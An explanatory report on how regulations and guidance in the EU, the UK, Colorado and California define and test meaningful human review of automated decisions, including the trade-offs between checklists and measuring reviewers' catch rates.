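Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a lengthening delay as a warning sign, because a serious incident could produce more flags than people can handle. In their example, an incident produces 5,000 flags and people can process 50 a week, so the backlog takes 100 weeks to clear. It would take that long only if people had to read every flag. Anthropic's software already produces about 100,000 flags in an ordinary week and filters out nearly all of them. At that rate, 5,000 more would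 add only two or three transcripts for people to read. People also may be able to read far more in an emergency than the 50 a week they read now. A company could test this by sending its reviewers several hundred planted transcripts in a day and recording how the delay and the catch rate change.

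## What do laws and regulators ask organisations to show?

An organisation may have to show that it has a reviewer, that the reviewer works in conditions that make a real review possible, or that the reviewer catches failures. Most current rules go no further than the second requirement. None of the binding rules in this table expressly requires an organisation to measure how often its reviewers catch failures.

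| Rule or guidance | Status in early December 2026 | What an organisation has to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | In force | A reviewer, and under the guidance some conditions |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Conditions |
| UK data protection law | In force | A reviewer with "meaningful" involvement |
| ICO guidance on human review | Advisory | Conditions and some measured results |
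| Dutch data protection authority's guidance | Advisory | Conditions |
| EDPS checklist | Voluntary | Conditions and measured results |
| Colorado's rules on automated decisions | Adopted, enforcement on hold | Conditions |
| California's privacy rules | Apply from January 2027 | Conditions |
| California's law on health-insurance denials | In force | A qualified reviewer who considers the patient's history |

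### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

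Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside its scope. An organisation therefore has an incentive to employ a reviewer, even one who never changes a decision.

Europe's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines in 2018 that a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies a system's output without any real influence on the result. Human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

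Courts have looked for evidence that the conditions exist in practice. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear how qualified the staff were.

Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A high rate of agreement may count against an organisation in court, even though it can't show whether reviewers are careful.

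### What the AI Act requires of suppliers and users

The AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between the provider, which supplies it, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

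Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also ensure that the input data they control is relevant to the system's purpose, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An information audit would need a record of what the reviewer opened, but the Act does not expressly require those logs to include it.

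The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns what reviewers are able to do, and a reviewer who is able to catch a failure may still miss it. A provider might try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a warning and a training module, but in Skitka's flight experiments, telling students that they had to verify the automated aid's instructions did not significantly reduce their errors.

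Article 15 of the Act requires providers to state a high-risk system's level of accuracy in its instructions for use, but the Act doesn't require anyone to state how accurate the people who check its decisions are.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where much of the most consequential use is likely to be.

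### Guidance in the UK and the Netherlands

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this has to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can do so in regulations.

The ICO's guidance on human review comes closer to measurement. It covers a test plan and a target accuracy, and suggests testing reviewers with misleading information ("mystery shopping"). But each organisation chooses its own target, so a company could set a target of 30% and meet it.

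In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority put its guidance on meaningful human intervention out for consultation. The guidance is organised as questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance. An organisation that answered them would learn a lot about its reviewers' working conditions, such as whether they are under time pressure, but not what share of the AI's failures those reviewers catch.

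### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS published its checklist on human intervention in May 2026, for EU institutions to use on their own systems. It comes closer than any of the other documents to the tests the benefits office ran. Four of its items correspond to them directly:

- Performance indicators for oversight, such as the error-detection rate and the frequency of overrides, which managers review periodically.
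- A maximum workload for each shift. Operators should also have no other tasks while they oversee the system.
- Audits of a defined share of decision logs, for example 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes in the sample.
- Regular injections of anomalies, with the accuracy and speed of operators' responses recorded each time.

An institution should inject anomalies only when it can do so without harming operators' performance or affecting individuals. This arguably rules out tests that take so much of reviewers' time that they handle real cases less well.

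Experiments support some of the other items. The gauge studies, for example, are a good reason to give overseers no other tasks. The EDPS also recommends periodically testing how operators decide without the system's help. This could show whether newer staff can judge a case for themselves, a skill that may have helped the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County.

Log audits and injected faults complement each other. If the benefits office audited 10% of its decisions, the work would take about 82 hours a month and find only about 20 wrong recommendations, too few for a precise catch rate. Injecting faults can produce enough cases much faster, while the audit can uncover kinds of failure that nobody thought to inject.

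The checklist has gaps as a test design. It does not mention clean controls (cases that contain no failure), so an institution could record a high detection rate without noticing that its operators object to everything. It also sets no minimum detection rate. The EDPS describes it as a self-assessment tool that is not designed for formal compliance assessment, so completing it does not show that an institution complies with the AI Act or data protection law.

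### Colorado's evidence of a real review

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare, education and public benefits when a tool "materially influences" the outcome. The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Matt Staney, who writes a newsletter on recruitment, quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026).

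Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that a tool influenced a hiring decision if it gave a person a score, rank, classification or recommendation and the employer looked at that output before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption, but needs evidence about how the decision-maker reached the decision. The rules list what counts, and the records described in earlier sections could supply most of it:

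| Evidence the rules accept | Records that might supply it |
|---|---|
| The person independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output | Interview notes, a log of the documents they opened |
| They had the time reasonably necessary | Active time on the case, compared with experts' times |
| They had authority to conduct their own review | Written instructions, job description |
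| They had expertise in the subject | Training and work history |
| The employer made a decision inconsistent with the output | Overrides, with reasons |

In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

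This is more specific than "meaningful human involvement", and it puts the burden of proof on the organisation. But the evidence concerns only the conditions of the review. An employer could prove that a manager had an hour, a full file and complete freedom to disagree without showing whether the manager would have noticed a missing reference.

The last item in the table could also mislead. A benefits reviewer who reversed 200 recommendations at random would have many decisions inconsistent with the system's output, but would nearly double the number of wrong decisions issued. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), participants in the October hearing on the draft rules asked whether regulators should judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Independence is the better standard,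 because a good reviewer of an accurate system will seldom change anything, but neither standard can replace knowing whether the changes were right.

The wording that Staney quotes seems to let an employer avoid the presumption by hiding the score until the manager has decided, which would encourage managers to judge before seeing the AI's answer. Hiding the score would not help if the tool had already chosen whom to interview, because a tool can also materially influence a decision by filtering or narrowing the information people consider, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the adopted rules.

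*Colorado's Updated AI Law* (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, 2026) notes that the law does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reader. The exclusion is narrow, but it could leave out a common source of undetected failures, because a tool that doesn't score or recommend anything can still produce a fluent summary that hides a missing page.

#### Review at the person's request

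Colorado also gives people a right to "meaningful human review" after an adverse decision. According to the business magazine ColoradoBiz, the reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to override the decision and consider the relevant available evidence, and must not simply default to the tool's output. Staney reports that organisations have 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review, and that AI "may not assist" in it. That ban should keep a second AI system from repeating the first one's mistake, although it might also stop a reviewer from using AI to search a long file.

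Organisations have to offer this review only where it is "commercially reasonable". The relevant factors include the potential harm to the person, the cost and the availability of qualified staff (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A company that refuses on these grounds has to support its refusal with specific evidence.

#### When Colorado can enforce the rules

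In early December the rules had been adopted but would not become final until 20 days after publication. The AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to file a motion to block the law, and that the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. Through 2030, the attorney general must generally give a business 60 days to fix an alleged violation before seeking penalties, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

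Businesses object to the cost and the timetable. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, Crenshaw (2026) noted in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The complaint about missing figures is reasonable, since nobody can judge whether the evidence is worth collecting without some idea of what it costs.

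### California's two approaches

California's new privacy rules for automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but there human review can take a tool outside the rules. They cover a tool only if it replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

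A business that meets all three conditions has no duties under California's rules for that tool. In Colorado, a human review doesn't automatically take a tool outside the law. California therefore gives businesses a stronger reason to improve their reviews and to exaggerate how good they are. Its definition resembles the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues but leaves out the reviewer's intentions and ability to stay alert, so a tired reviewer with a productivity target could satisfy it.

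An older California law, SB 1120, has applied to health insurers since January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool" used in these reviews, so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing that its software only matches codes, as Cigna argues about PXDX.

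SB 1120 also requires insurers to review their tools' performance and outcomes periodically. As in the AI Act, this review covers the software and not the physician who signs the decision. Colorado has passed a law on AI in health-insurance decisions, HB 26-1139, which the National Law Review lists as taking effect in January 2027.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Green doubts that people can do the oversight many government policies require, and also argues that requiring it can legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can point to the person who checks it, which gives officials and courts less reason to ask whether the agency should use it. When the algorithm fails, the front-line worker can become what is known as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

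In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned in the way Green worries about. It allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they would keep their discretion to disagree with it. If judges rarely disagree with the score, or disagree in the wrong cases, that discretion protects defendants less than the court assumed.

Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine and approve the plan.

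This could delay useful systems. Suppose benefits staff working without AI would get 400 claims in 10,000 wrong. The AI system and its reviewers together issue 146 wrong decisions, so claimants would be better off with them even though the reviewers catch only 27% of failures. An agency also can't fully measure its reviewers before the system is in use, though it could run the system on old claims and test reviewers on the results.

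But Green's objection still applies to this example. Any good grounds the office has for using the system come from comparing 146 with 400, and nobody can learn either number just from knowing that a reviewer is present. The EDPS reaches a similar conclusion about the worst systems. It says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the institution should not put it into production until it has fixed the problem.

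### Checklists or empirical tests?

Writing about the AI Act in 2025, Langer and colleagues describe compliance checks ranging from a simple checklist to an experiment. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a working stop button. In an experiment, researchers would record whether overseers detected bad outputs and overrode them correctly while monitoring the system for a set time.

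Checklists have advantages besides their lower price. An organisation can complete one before a system goes live and without deceiving its staff. A checklist can also reveal a specific defect, such as managers forbidding overrides, that would be hard to identify from a low catch rate alone. For a company that makes 20 hires a year, a checklist may be the only practical option, because a test with 60 planted applications would use three times as many applications as the company has successful real ones.

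Langer and colleagues point out that the list could always be extended with more detailed items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, especially if an organisation explains its choices afterwards. The benefits office could truthfully tick "trained", "aware" and "able to override" even though its reviewers approved 146 wrong decisions a month.

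An empirical test would expose this, but it is costly. Langer and colleagues also point out that the results may not carry over to another setting, and may become out of date after a system update or a change of staff.

The benefits office's seeded test took about 51 hours of experts' reading and 21 hours of reviewers' time. The total of 72 hours is equivalent to about 3.4% of the 2,100 hours its five reviewers work in three months, not counting the time needed to build and withdraw the seeds. That seems manageable for an office that decides 30,000 claims in those months, but a clinic with one part-time reviewer would need about as many hours of expert reading.

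Even a good test has no agreed pass mark. Most proficiency tests for US clinical laboratories do have one, typically four correct results out of five, because an outside body can send many laboratories the same samples. AI failures depend on the software and the task, so two organisations rarely face comparable faults. Langer and colleagues note that some outputs, such as possibly unfair ones, may not even have an agreed right answer.

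A pass mark on the catch rate alone could also reward the wrong organisation. Suppose that two offices each decide 10,000 claims:

| | Wrong recommendations | Catch rate | Wrong decisions issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, weak reviewers | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| Poor system, strong reviewers | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |

With a pass mark of 50%, the first office would fail and the second would pass, though the second issues nearly three times as many wrong decisions. A regulator could instead set a limit on wrong decisions, but the regulator would then depend on each office's estimate of how many errors its system makes.

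Another option is to require organisations to report their results but not to meet a pass mark. Regulators could then compare results from year to year and investigate offices whose reviewers miss nearly all the planted cases. Regulators would also need to see examples of those cases.
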